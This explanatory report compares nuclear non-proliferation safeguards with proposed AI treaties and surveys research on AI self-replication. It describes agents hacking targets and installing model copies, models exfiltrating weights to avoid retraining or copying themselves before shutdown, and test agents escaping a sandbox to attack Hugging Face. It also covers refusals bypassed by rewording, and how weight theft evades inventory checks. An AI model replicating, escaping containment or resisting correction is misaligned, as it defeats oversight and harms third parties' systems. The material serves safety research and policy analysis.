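# Nuclear-style treaties, AI that copies itself, and the race between the United States and China

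## What does the nuclear non-proliferation regime do?

The nuclear non-proliferation regime is the set of treaties, inspections and trade rules that states use to try to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. Its core is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, carries out the inspections. Since 2023, some AI executives, politicians and scholars have called for a similar regime to govern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One difficulty is that a trained AI model is a computer file, so its holder can copy it for almost nothing, and researchers have begun to measure how far AI systems can make such copies themselves. Another is that the companies building these models are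 mostly in the United States and China, and each country has reason to fear that the other would use any halt to pull ahead.

### The bargain of 1968

By the early 1960s American officials expected nuclear weapons to spread widely, and Washington and Moscow, rivals in most other things, shared an interest in preventing it. Serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965. The resulting treaty sorts its members into two classes. Article IX reserves the status of "nuclear-weapon state" for countries that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state. The main obligations follow from that split:

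- Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand over nuclear weapons or help anyone else to make them.
- Under Article II, all other members promise not to acquire them.
- Under Article III, those other members accept IAEA safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the agency checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.
- Article IV preserves every member's right to civil nuclear energy and calls for technical cooperation.
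- Under Article VI, all members undertake to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. The article has no deadline.
- Article X allows a member to leave on three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

In what diplomats call the "grand bargain", most countries agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for help with nuclear power and a promise of disarmament with no set date. In *Disarmament by Replacement*, Williams (2026) describes a decades-long dispute over when and why states should disarm, and observes that they have almost never given up weapons they still valued.

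Several countries with nuclear ambitions stayed out of the treaty at first, according to a 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk by Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy. They included France and China, whose arsenals the treaty would have recognised, along with Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. Most of them joined in the 1990s. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003. Almost every other country is a member.

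Existing arsenals have been reduced through arms limitation agreements, mostly between Washington and Moscow, rather than through non-proliferation. New START, signed in 2010, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also let each side's inspectors visit the other's bases, with no role for the IAEA. The treaty that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987 went further and abolished an entire class of ground-launched missiles. In such agreements, both parties already have the weapon, each inspects the other, and each can respond to cheating by building more.

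In a pause, the parties stop advancing for a limited time, without giving up what they have or accepting permanent exclusion. The closest nuclear precedent is the moratorium on test explosions that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union observed from late 1958 until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The three countries relied on parallel announcements, without a treaty or inspectors.

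### How safeguards work

Safeguards are bookkeeping with inspectors behind it. Under the basic agreement a government declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. The IAEA divides each facility into accounting areas, and the operator records what enters and leaves each one. From time to time the operator takes a physical inventory, and the agency then works out a simple balance:

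material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

Measurement is never exact, so the result is seldom zero, and inspectors ask whether the gap is bigger than measurement error can explain. They count and weigh items, take samples, put seals on containers, review footage from the agency's cameras, and wipe surfaces for stray particles. Wiping surfaces is powerful because, as Afina and Lewis (2023) point out in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, plutonium and highly enriched uranium have unique signatures, and the tiniest traces can expose secret work.

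The agency judges how much a gap matters by the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during production. The figure for plutonium is 8 kilograms. For uranium, the agency counts only the isotope uranium-235, and the figure is 25 kilograms in highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) and 75 kilograms in uranium below 20%. The agency aims to detect a diversion within about a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The deadlines are longer for materials that a state would need more time to turn into a weapon.

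These numbers work better for a research reactor than for a large plant. If a reprocessing plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements have an uncertainty of 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. At plants of that size, the agency cannot tell from the accounts alone whether plutonium has been diverted, so it relies heavily on cameras, seals and inspectors who are always on site.

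Besides inspecting the material a country already has, the regime uses export controls to restrict what it can buy. In 1974 nuclear exporters adopted a "trigger list" of items that a seller may supply only if the buyer accepts IAEA safeguards. They also formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets voluntary guidelines for sensitive exports. Governments then wrote these rules into their own law.

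The International Atomic Energy Agency cannot punish states itself, but it can report them to the UN Security Council, which has authorised sanctions against Iraq, Iran and North Korea. Some governments have also used force on their own, as Israel did when it bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. The United States offered to protect allies that went without nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within the Warsaw Pact.

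### The record

In February 1963 the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, gave President Kennedy a secret study that named eight states that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. A month later Kennedy publicly warned that 15 to 25 states might have the capability by the 1970s. Today nine countries have nuclear weapons (the five that the treaty recognises, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea). Of McNamara's eight, only China and Israel had them by 1973. India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa later built six warheads and dismantled them. The other four never built any.

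The treaty's own contribution is harder to judge. Robichaud, in Asterisk, likens the early NPT to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier", and says the regime gained real strength only with the reaction to India's nuclear test. After that test, the CIA listed ten more countries with the potential and incentive to follow. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did. Robichaud argues that the great majority of governments decided the bomb's drawbacks outweighed its benefits, and that alliances, export controls, the threat of sanctions and a growing norm against nuclear weapons all influenced them. If he is right, the inspectors mostly checked on states that had little wish to cheat. An AI regime would have a harder job, because governments and companies want AI for civilian as well as military reasons.

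Iraq and North Korea both tried to cheat, and they exposed different weaknesses in the regime. In the 1980s Iraq ran a covert weapons programme at undeclared sites while inspectors kept visiting its declared ones. The outside world learned the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War, when special UN teams dismantled it. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and faster access, but it applies only to states that accept it (140 of them when Robichaud wrote). In North Korea, inspectors found in 1992 that their samples did not match the plutonium history the government had declared, but the government still went on to extract more plutonium, leave the treaty and test a bomb in 2006.

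Afina and Lewis nonetheless call the agency "extraordinarily successful" at safeguarding, except in Iraq, and credit it with helping to reverse violations everywhere but North Korea. They counted Iran as a success "thus far", but later events have undermined that judgement. American and Israeli attempts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to bargain away its programme have not succeeded, according to *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), a paper from Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

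Diplomacy around the treaty is also going badly. Members meet every five years to review it, and in spring 2026 they failed to agree on an outcome document for the third conference in a row. Williams reports that the ostensible cause was language about Iran. The Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) noted that the conference also did nothing about the connection between AI and nuclear weapons.

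The superpower arms limitation agreements that politicians now cite as a model for AI have held up less well than non-proliferation. New START expired in February 2026 with no successor, so no treaty now limits American and Russian strategic forces. Perry World House attributes this largely to the war in Ukraine and to American worries that China's build-up had made the US arsenal too small. It doubts that the old treaty-based approach can return in a world of three nuclear "peers".

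### What an AI inspector would have to count

A nuclear inspector counts metal. The equivalents in AI are less familiar.

**Weights** are the numbers inside a model that determine how it turns an input into an output. A frontier model may have a trillion or more. At one byte each, a trillion weights take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

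**Training** produces the weights. A developer sets them to random numbers, has the model predict pieces of text (or other data), measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Software repeats this over trillions of pieces of text, and further rounds of training then teach the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months.

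Running a model, which engineers call inference, means feeding it an input and computing the output from weights that stay fixed. It takes far less hardware than training. One copy of a large model may need only one server with several chips, though a company with millions of customers runs many copies at once.

**Compute** is the computing work that both activities consume, or the hardware that does it. Engineers count the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb puts training at 6 FLOP per weight for each token (a word or fragment of a word) of training text, and running at 2 FLOP per weight for each token of output. A model with a trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens of training text would therefore need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. An answer of 1,300 tokens would take about 2.6 × 10¹⁵. Training costs as much as some 46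 billion such answers, which helps to explain why many proposals for AI inspection focus on training. (The rule overstates the cost for models that use only some of their weights at a time.)

**Open-weight release** means publishing a model's weights for anyone to download. People can then run the model on their own machines, alter it, and remove its safeguards with further training. The developer can stop offering the file but cannot recall copies already downloaded. Several leading Chinese developers and some American ones publish their models this way.

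### Who wants a nuclear model, and which one

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts" (quoted in Asterisk). Superintelligence here means AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field. They proposed an international authority that could inspect any project above a threshold of capability or compute, require audits and restrict deployment. The proposal included inspections like the IAEA's but not the treaty's central feature, a division between countries that may build the technology and countries that may not. OpenAI had a stake in the design, since it would have been among the first organisations inspected and among those best able to afford inspection. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, backed a similar agency, while Afina and Lewis objected that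 IAEA-style verification would not work for software because it is intangible.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, was more tentative. In an interview with the Guardian in October 2023, he suggested starting with a scientific panel like the UN's climate panel, then adding an international laboratory for safety research and perhaps one day an equivalent of the IAEA to audit AI systems. His biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, made the stronger call for an AI version of the NPT itself in a *Foreign Affairs* article, which the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* quotes. The two proposals are easy to confuse, but an audit body would do much less than a treaty that keeps a technology from spreading.

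*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses "nonproliferation" for a narrower aim: keeping dangerous capabilities away from rogue actors such as terrorists. According to a summary from the Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks directs, that means securing chips, guarding information such as model weights, and building safeguards into the models. States would meanwhile keep competing and deter each other's bids for dominance by threatening sabotage. At the time, Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a company that sold training data to AI developers.

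Members of Congress use the nuclear analogy more loosely. One sponsor of a bill to ban superintelligence called for "nonproliferation of artificial superintelligence" modeled on Cold War efforts, in remarks transcribed by the clip service Grabien. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so this would ban it for everyone, whereas the NPT let five states keep their nuclear weapons. The bill's Senate sponsor, Bernie Sanders (2026), instead cited the Reagan-Gorbachev agreement and asked Presidents Trump and Xi to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

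Representative Ro Khanna proposed the fullest plan from a legislator in autumn 2026. He is a California Democrat whose district covers part of Silicon Valley, and the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China. His Fox News opinion piece, *US and China can't afford an AI arms race* (2026), called for a US-China treaty with five pillars, including a global pause on superintelligence and kill switches for all advanced models. In later remarks, reported in IANS's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs* (2026), he listed the five as a global pause on recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself), a global pause on artificial general intelligence, mandatory kill switches, mandatory auditing, and verification.

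Khanna's nuclear precedent is arms control between rivals. In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) of an interview on 20 September, he cited Reagan's "trust and verify" and called for international monitoring, including checks at data centres on whether a model is being trained or only run. He has wavered on how long the restrictions should last. In that interview, and again a week later on NBC, he wanted an outright ban on self-improving AI. Unlike a pause, a ban needs no plan for ending it. By December he was telling colleagues that a comprehensive treaty "will not happen tomorrow" with Trump in the White House. IANS reports that he turned to narrower steps the two governments could take sooner, beginning with protecting the internet from automated attacks.

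## Can AI systems copy themselves?

AI systems can copy themselves under test conditions. They have broken into computers, installed a working model there and started it, with no human help after the first instruction. But researchers had set up those computers to be easy to break into, and as of October 2026 nobody had publicly confirmed a case outside a test.

### Three kinds of copying

The word "copying" covers three different events, and each would pose a different problem for a treaty.

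In the simplest case, a person copies the model, and the model itself plays no part. Someone downloads an open-weight model, or an insider or hacker steals the weights of a closed one, and runs the file on other hardware. People download and run open-weight models every day.

An AI system self-replicates when it installs a working copy of a model and its supporting software on another machine without human help. A model's weights can't do anything without that software. A program called a harness (or scaffold) turns the model's output into commands on a computer and feeds the results back to the model. Engineers call the model and harness together an agent. A complete copy needs the weights, the software that runs them, the harness, and instructions for the new copy to follow.

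An AI system might also build a successor by training a new model, which takes far more computing power than duplicating an old one. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), Arend Hintze, a researcher at Dalarna University in Sweden, points out that copying a weight file is exact and takes little computing power, whereas a model that builds a successor must write the new model's code and then train it. He asked nine leading models to write a short program that trains a tiny language model to output the same program, so that the cycle can repeat. Five succeeded, but the offspring could do nothing except reproduce. He then tried using a real model, one of the smallest available, to train a successor to have the same knowledge. That took billions of tokens and days of chip time, and the successor acquired only part of the knowledge. Hintze considers this route infeasible for large models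 for now.

AI companies are also moving toward the same end by using their models in their own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model reruns the analysis behind a published paper. Success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Jungco's *Anthropic Warning* notes that people still choose the research goals, judge the results and decide which systems go forward. Ro Khanna's proposed pause on recursive self-improvement would apply to this kind of work, but it would not stop an existing model from installing copies of itself, because copying requires no improvement.

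### The first tests

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, developed the idea of testing for self-replication. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) studied "autonomous replication and adaptation", an AI system's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles. They warned that once a system could do all this, it might become much harder to set bounds on what else it could do. Later researchers tested different parts of this definition, which is one reason their headline results seem to conflict.

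In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* divided self-copying into four abilities. A system would have to get hold of its own weights, install itself on new computers, obtain money or computing power, and keep its access for a long time without humans regaining control. The institute wrote 86 tasks in 20 families, including mundane ones such as opening an account with a cloud provider.

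The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, and in nine of them when given the hardest versions. The scoring was generous, since a model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts. Models were good at buying computing power and handling cryptocurrency. They failed the identity checks that banks use, and they struggled to set up copies that would keep running or to get model weights past realistic defences. Black, Stickland and colleagues, who built the tests, concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

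Testing each part of a task separately works better for ruling the danger out than for confirming it, because a system that cannot do the parts probably cannot do the whole task, but one that can do every part may still fail to complete them in sequence. For example, if each of eight steps succeeds 70% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 6% of the time. The scores may also have understated what the models could do, because in some runs a model claimed to have finished a task without taking any action, or refused to continue after identifying the environment as simulated.

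Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai instead tested the whole process, though in an easier version. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* describes their first experiment, in which a model from Meta made a working copy of itself in five of ten trials and a model from Alibaba did so in nine of ten. The group followed up in March 2025 with *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), which tested 32 AI systems in ten trials each. The researchers told each system to replicate but not how. A trial succeeded if a separate copy was running at the end and answered queries.

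Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once. The smallest of these had about 14 billion parameters (weights) and could run on a personal computer. The success rate rose with size, from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion. The researchers mainly chose open-weight models because a closed model runs on its developer's servers and is accessed over the internet, so an agent that copies only its harness still depends on those servers.

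Pan and colleagues presented their result as a challenge to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had tested their own models on sub-tasks and judged the risk low. Much of the disagreement is over definitions. The Fudan team counted a copy that an AI system made on "a target device which it has access to", so the system did not have to break into a computer, pay for one or avoid detection. The copying took place between isolated environments on a physical server in the laboratory. The experiments showed that mid-sized models could install copies of themselves, but not whether they could obtain a machine to do it on.

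### Breaking in as well as copying

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, added the missing step in May 2026. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which an agent received a single instruction. The agent then had to gain control of a second computer, copy a model, its software and its harness there, and start the model. Palisade counted an attempt as a success when the copied model answered queries.

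| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | Successes in runs without a refusal | Success rate | Rate if refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
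| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT are closed models, and an agent that uses them over the internet has no access to their weights. Palisade therefore gave those agents the weights of Qwen, an open-weight family from Alibaba. In the 81% of attempts where Opus 4.6 succeeded, it installed Qwen on the target, not itself. To copy itself, Opus would first have to get its own weights out of Anthropic's systems, which Palisade did not test, and then find hardware able to run them. Air and colleagues included the closed models to estimate what open-weight models might do once they catch up.

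The Qwen models copied themselves. The rate for Qwen3.6-27B matches that of GPT-5.4, but there were so few runs that the true rate for either could be anywhere from about 20% to 50%. The smaller Qwen model needs only one data-centre chip, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour.

Palisade made the targets vulnerable on purpose. Each had one simple flaw and none of the monitoring a company would normally run, and the login details were stored where an intruder could find them. The instruction also named the target. In the real world, an agent would have to search for computers it could reach and break into, with suitable chips and, for the larger Qwen model, more than 100 gigabytes of free space. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory.

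Opus 4, released in May 2025, gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but left a working copy in only two. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, gained control in 35 of 36 and left a working copy in 29. Almost all the progress was therefore in the long, fiddly job of moving the files and getting the software to run. Because the targets were so weak, the experiment provides much less evidence about progress in breaking into well-defended computers.

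Palisade also tested whether a copy could make another copy. The researchers set up four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on the first. The model installed itself on the second machine, that copy installed itself on the third, and the next copy did the same on the fourth. The researchers stopped the sequence after 2 hours and 41 minutes. This demonstration did not measure a success rate. In repeated trials with the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third.

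Low success rates like these would not necessarily prevent spread. A population of copies grows if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before someone removes it. At 6% per attempt, a copy would need about 17 attempts to expect one success, which is easy for software if it can find 17 suitable machines.

In computer security, a worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer without human input. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who heads innovation at a Swiss business school, called the result "a worm with a planner attached". *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's co-founders, reports that a group led from Toronto has built a similar prototype, which runs AI models on the machines it takes over.

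### Television boxes instead of data centres

If servers with powerful chips are scarce, an AI might copy itself onto weaker machines, which are plentiful. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within a year AI might hijack "the entire internet" with "a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked devices under an attacker's control (The Korea Times, *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns*, 2026). Cybersecurity experts object that AI models would be too big to move around efficiently and could not find enough computing power to operate independently (Global News, *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*).

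On 12 October, Anthropic replied with experiments. Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested the obstacles separately in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*.

The researchers began with computing power. A model with 26 billion parameters does not fit on a cheap Android television box, which has 1 to 4 gigabytes of memory, so they split one across 15 boxes. It ran at 0.39 tokens a second, so an answer of 1,300 tokens would take nearly an hour.

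Next they tested whether a model could set itself up on unfamiliar hardware. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of device. According to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech news report on the study, this took the smaller model 28 to 51 hours and a larger one 71 to 150 hours. The report also says that the success rate for setting up rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% when each generation passed its notes to the next. Hintze argues that a model which copies its weights exactly cannot evolve, because nothing varies from one generation to the next. That is true of the weights, but copies can still inherit notes from earlier generations.

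The last experiment covered the whole cycle of finding a device, getting in, installing a model and starting again. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, completed the cycle and spread across eight devices. These were software imitations of real devices, and they let the agent in without a password. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model tested that completed the cycle, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*.

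No model small enough for cheap devices has yet combined the steps without mistakes, and the model that managed the steps is too large for such devices. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to close this gap by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and say replicators that carry their own weights may be possible soon after. Palisade's results make it plausible that small models will close the gap by then. Qwen3.5-35B never produced a working copy in 25 runs, but its successor of the same size did in 13% of runs. It is less clear that success on emulated devices would carry over to real ones.

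Even if an AI system did copy itself across a botnet, the copies together would have far too little computing power to train a rival to the leading models. Anthropic's researchers based their estimates on Kimwolf, a real botnet that Cybernews puts at more than 1.8 million Android devices. They estimated that a network of that size could hold about 133,000 copies of a model, with the combined power of at most about 40 H100s, a common Nvidia data-centre chip. The copies would also spread slowly, taking days to double in number. But such a botnet could still do damage and would be hard to remove, because it would have no central point to switch off.

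Some security specialists think Anthropic oversold the work. Michael Bailey, quoted in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026), objected that the break-in was trivial and the network was emulated. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that running a small model on cheap televisions "does not a security crisis make", and detected some "vendor exaggeration", according to Global News. Anthropic has a stake in the matter because it sells closed models, and its warning is about open-weight models, several of them from competitors in China.

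Bailey is right about the experiment, but easy break-ins also happen in real life. Centrum.cz reports that some cheap television boxes leave the factory with the same kind of opening, which Kimwolf exploited. Criminals could therefore already hijack such devices without AI, but AI might add the ability to improvise. The Mirai botnet of 2016 relied on attacks its makers had prepared for a limited range of devices, whereas an AI agent could work out how to enter and use a device that nobody had prepared it for. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, told Global News that this worried him even though the tests took place in controlled conditions.

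### Ability and inclination

These experiments tested whether a system could replicate when told to. There is less evidence on whether a system would try to replicate without being told.

Most of that evidence comes from situations that researchers designed to provoke the behaviour. Air and colleagues cite a study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a cluster of machines and were under pressure to keep a service running. In another experiment, Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, and it then tried to copy out its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control group. Pan and colleagues report cases in which a system working on an unrelated task found signs that it would be shut down and copied itself before that happened.

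The AI Security Institute, by contrast, reported no spontaneous attempts to replicate in its evaluations, even though models' success rate on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Air and colleagues accept that current systems may have no lasting drive to replicate, but they expect this could change as companies train models to pursue longer goals. An agent is more likely to finish a long task if nobody shuts it down, so training that rewards finishing might also reward avoiding shutdown. This is a prediction from theory, and the institute's results do not yet support it.

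Whether an open-weight model is inclined to copy itself may not matter much, because a criminal or a government can tell it to. In Palisade's tests, some models often refused. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 first-jump runs, and GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82. But rewording the request sometimes got around a refusal, and whoever holds the weights can train refusals away. The developer of a closed model controls its weights and can watch how people use it, so the more worrying case there is a model that tries to escape on its own.

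Air and colleagues point out that companies have given replication a smaller role in their safety rules. Anthropic originally treated replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company releases a model.

### What happened at Hugging Face

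Between 11 and 13 July 2026, a large-scale attack breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts open-weight models for download. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. They had been taking a cybersecurity test and had got out of an environment that was supposed to isolate them.

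METR published its investigation in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring system worked.

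The incident showed that agents could keep working outside the limits of a test, divide a job among themselves and spread it over several machines, including someone else's. These abilities are part of what RepliBench calls persistence. The incident also bears on inclination, since no one had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

The incident was not self-replication, because no model copied its weights to an outside computer and went on running there independently. The figure of 1,200 agents can mislead, because an agent is a running session and one copy of the weights can serve many sessions at once. OpenAI could stop these agents by no longer serving the model they depended on, but that would not stop a model running from its own copy of the weights on an outside computer. The incident still alarmed OpenAI enough for it to pause some of its training.

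It also prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three occasions when a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. This happened partly because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains. The first search covered about 141,000 records and missed some. In August Anthropic identified a fourth incident, from January 2026, and widened the search to roughly 481 million records. In these cases, too, a model accessed other people's systems rather than installing itself and escaping control.

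In autumn 2026, AI replication outside tests and beyond anyone's control remained a forecast. Anthropic stressed that its experiments had not shown a rogue system spreading across real household devices, according to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that nobody yet knows how likely it is: "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

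An unconfirmed case could in principle exist. Hintze argued in November that the secret spread of a current large model would be easy to detect because storing and running it takes so much hardware, though he added that better hardware and algorithms could change this. His argument is strongest for models that need data-centre chips, whose owners pay for them and tend to notice when someone else uses them. It is weaker for a small model spread over thousands of television boxes, since millions of those boxes already belong to botnets without their owners noticing.

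## Which nuclear safeguards fail when the weapon can be copied?

Copying defeats the nuclear safeguards that depend on counting or recovering a weapon's material. It weakens those that depend on early warning, a government accountable for the material, or fear of punishment. Limits on hardware hold up best, because a copied model still needs a machine to run on.

| Safeguard | If people copy the weights | If the system copies itself |
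|---|---|---|
| Counting the stock | Fails, because the original stays in place | Fails, because copies appear outside anyone's books |
| Timely warning | Mostly fails, because copying takes hours | Partly survives, because repeated break-ins leave traces |
| A responsible state | Survives for closed models, but not after open release | Each state controls only the machines on its own territory |
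| Reversal by dismantling | Nobody can prove that every copy is gone | Defenders must find and remove copies faster than they appear |
| Deterrence | Works on companies and states, less well on anonymous thieves | Works on the people who build or release the system, not on the system |
| A scarce input | Hardware stays scarce, but weights do not | The number of usable machines limits the spread |

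### A theft that leaves no gap

The basic nuclear test is the material balance, which compares what the books say a site should hold with what inspectors find there. Suppose a plutonium store starts the year with 100 kilograms, receives 40 and ships 30. It should hold 110 kilograms. If a thief has taken 8 kilograms, which the agency counts as potentially enough for a bomb, inspectors will measure about 102:

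material unaccounted for = (100 + 40 − 30) − 102 = 8 kilograms

Now suppose an AI company keeps a register of every copy of a model. It starts with three copies, makes two more for new data centres and deletes one, so it should have four. An employee then copies the file onto a portable drive. The company still has four copies:

copies unaccounted for = (3 + 2 − 1) − 4 = 0

A plant that handles nuclear material in bulk expects a small difference between its recorded and measured inventory because of measurement error. For separate items that inspectors can count, the U.S. Department of Energy explains, the difference should be zero, and any other figure calls for an investigation. Copies of a file can also be counted, but a thief can make a new copy and leave the existing ones in place, so the difference is still zero after a theft.

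The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists ways to hide a diversion of nuclear material, such as falsifying records, installing dummy fuel assemblies, or borrowing material from another site until the inspectors leave. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the person who copies it has no missing material to hide.

A company could instead log every time someone reads the weights. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) explains why even tamper-proof logs might not be enough. Training a frontier model puts copies of its weights on many chips and saves more copies along the way, so ordinary work creates many legitimate duplicates. Someone with access to the hardware might also reconstruct the weights from side channels, which are signals that computers give off as they run, such as their power use. This would be easiest for the developer, the party that inspectors need to watch under a treaty.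 Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier development, but opponents of a nuclear-style treaty also point out how easily software spreads.

Inspectors would also have trouble recognising what they found. Nuclear verification depends on physical measurements that experts can check independently, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out. Its example is a pair of Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, although the 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors could check for a physical difference because the missiles carried different warhead arrangements. A digital fingerprint can identify an exact copy of an AI model's weight file, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Tests can reveal that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it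 lacks one, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026).

The material balance also assumes that the stock cannot grow by itself, but a self-replicating system can add copies on undeclared machines. The closest nuclear parallel is a secret plant, which is harder to hide because it needs a large building, equipment and staff. A hijacked server looks the same from outside as it did before.

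### Hours instead of weeks

Nuclear inspectors' deadlines depend on how long a state would need to convert diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium that is already metal, and up to a year for low-enriched uranium. If inspectors report the diversion within that time, governments can act before the weapon exists.

Model weights need no conversion, so whoever receives a copy can run it as soon as they have suitable hardware. The largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) a second could transfer a file of that size in about 2 hours and 13 minutes. In the seven days that a state would need to shape plutonium metal, the same connection could send 75 copies one after another.

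A developer could slow a theft by limiting how fast data leaves the computers that hold its model's weights. At 10 megabits a second, the same terabyte would take just over nine days. But a thief might compress the file, carry it out on a drive, or send it in small pieces over several months. Nuclear inspectors worry about similar gradual theft, which they call protracted diversion. The limit also slows only the first copy, because once the file is outside, the thief can duplicate it without that restriction.

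Even a prompt warning would help less with a copied AI model than with stolen plutonium. Police can end the danger by seizing the plutonium, but seizing one copy of a model leaves the others in place. Defenders would mainly learn which model to prepare for.

Governments may also get no clear signal that a rival has reached a dangerous level of AI. Iskander Rehman, in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, notes that American and British weather aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 by catching radioactive dust on paper filters. He doubts that any equivalent will exist for the first superintelligence, and people may take some time to agree that a system is superintelligent.

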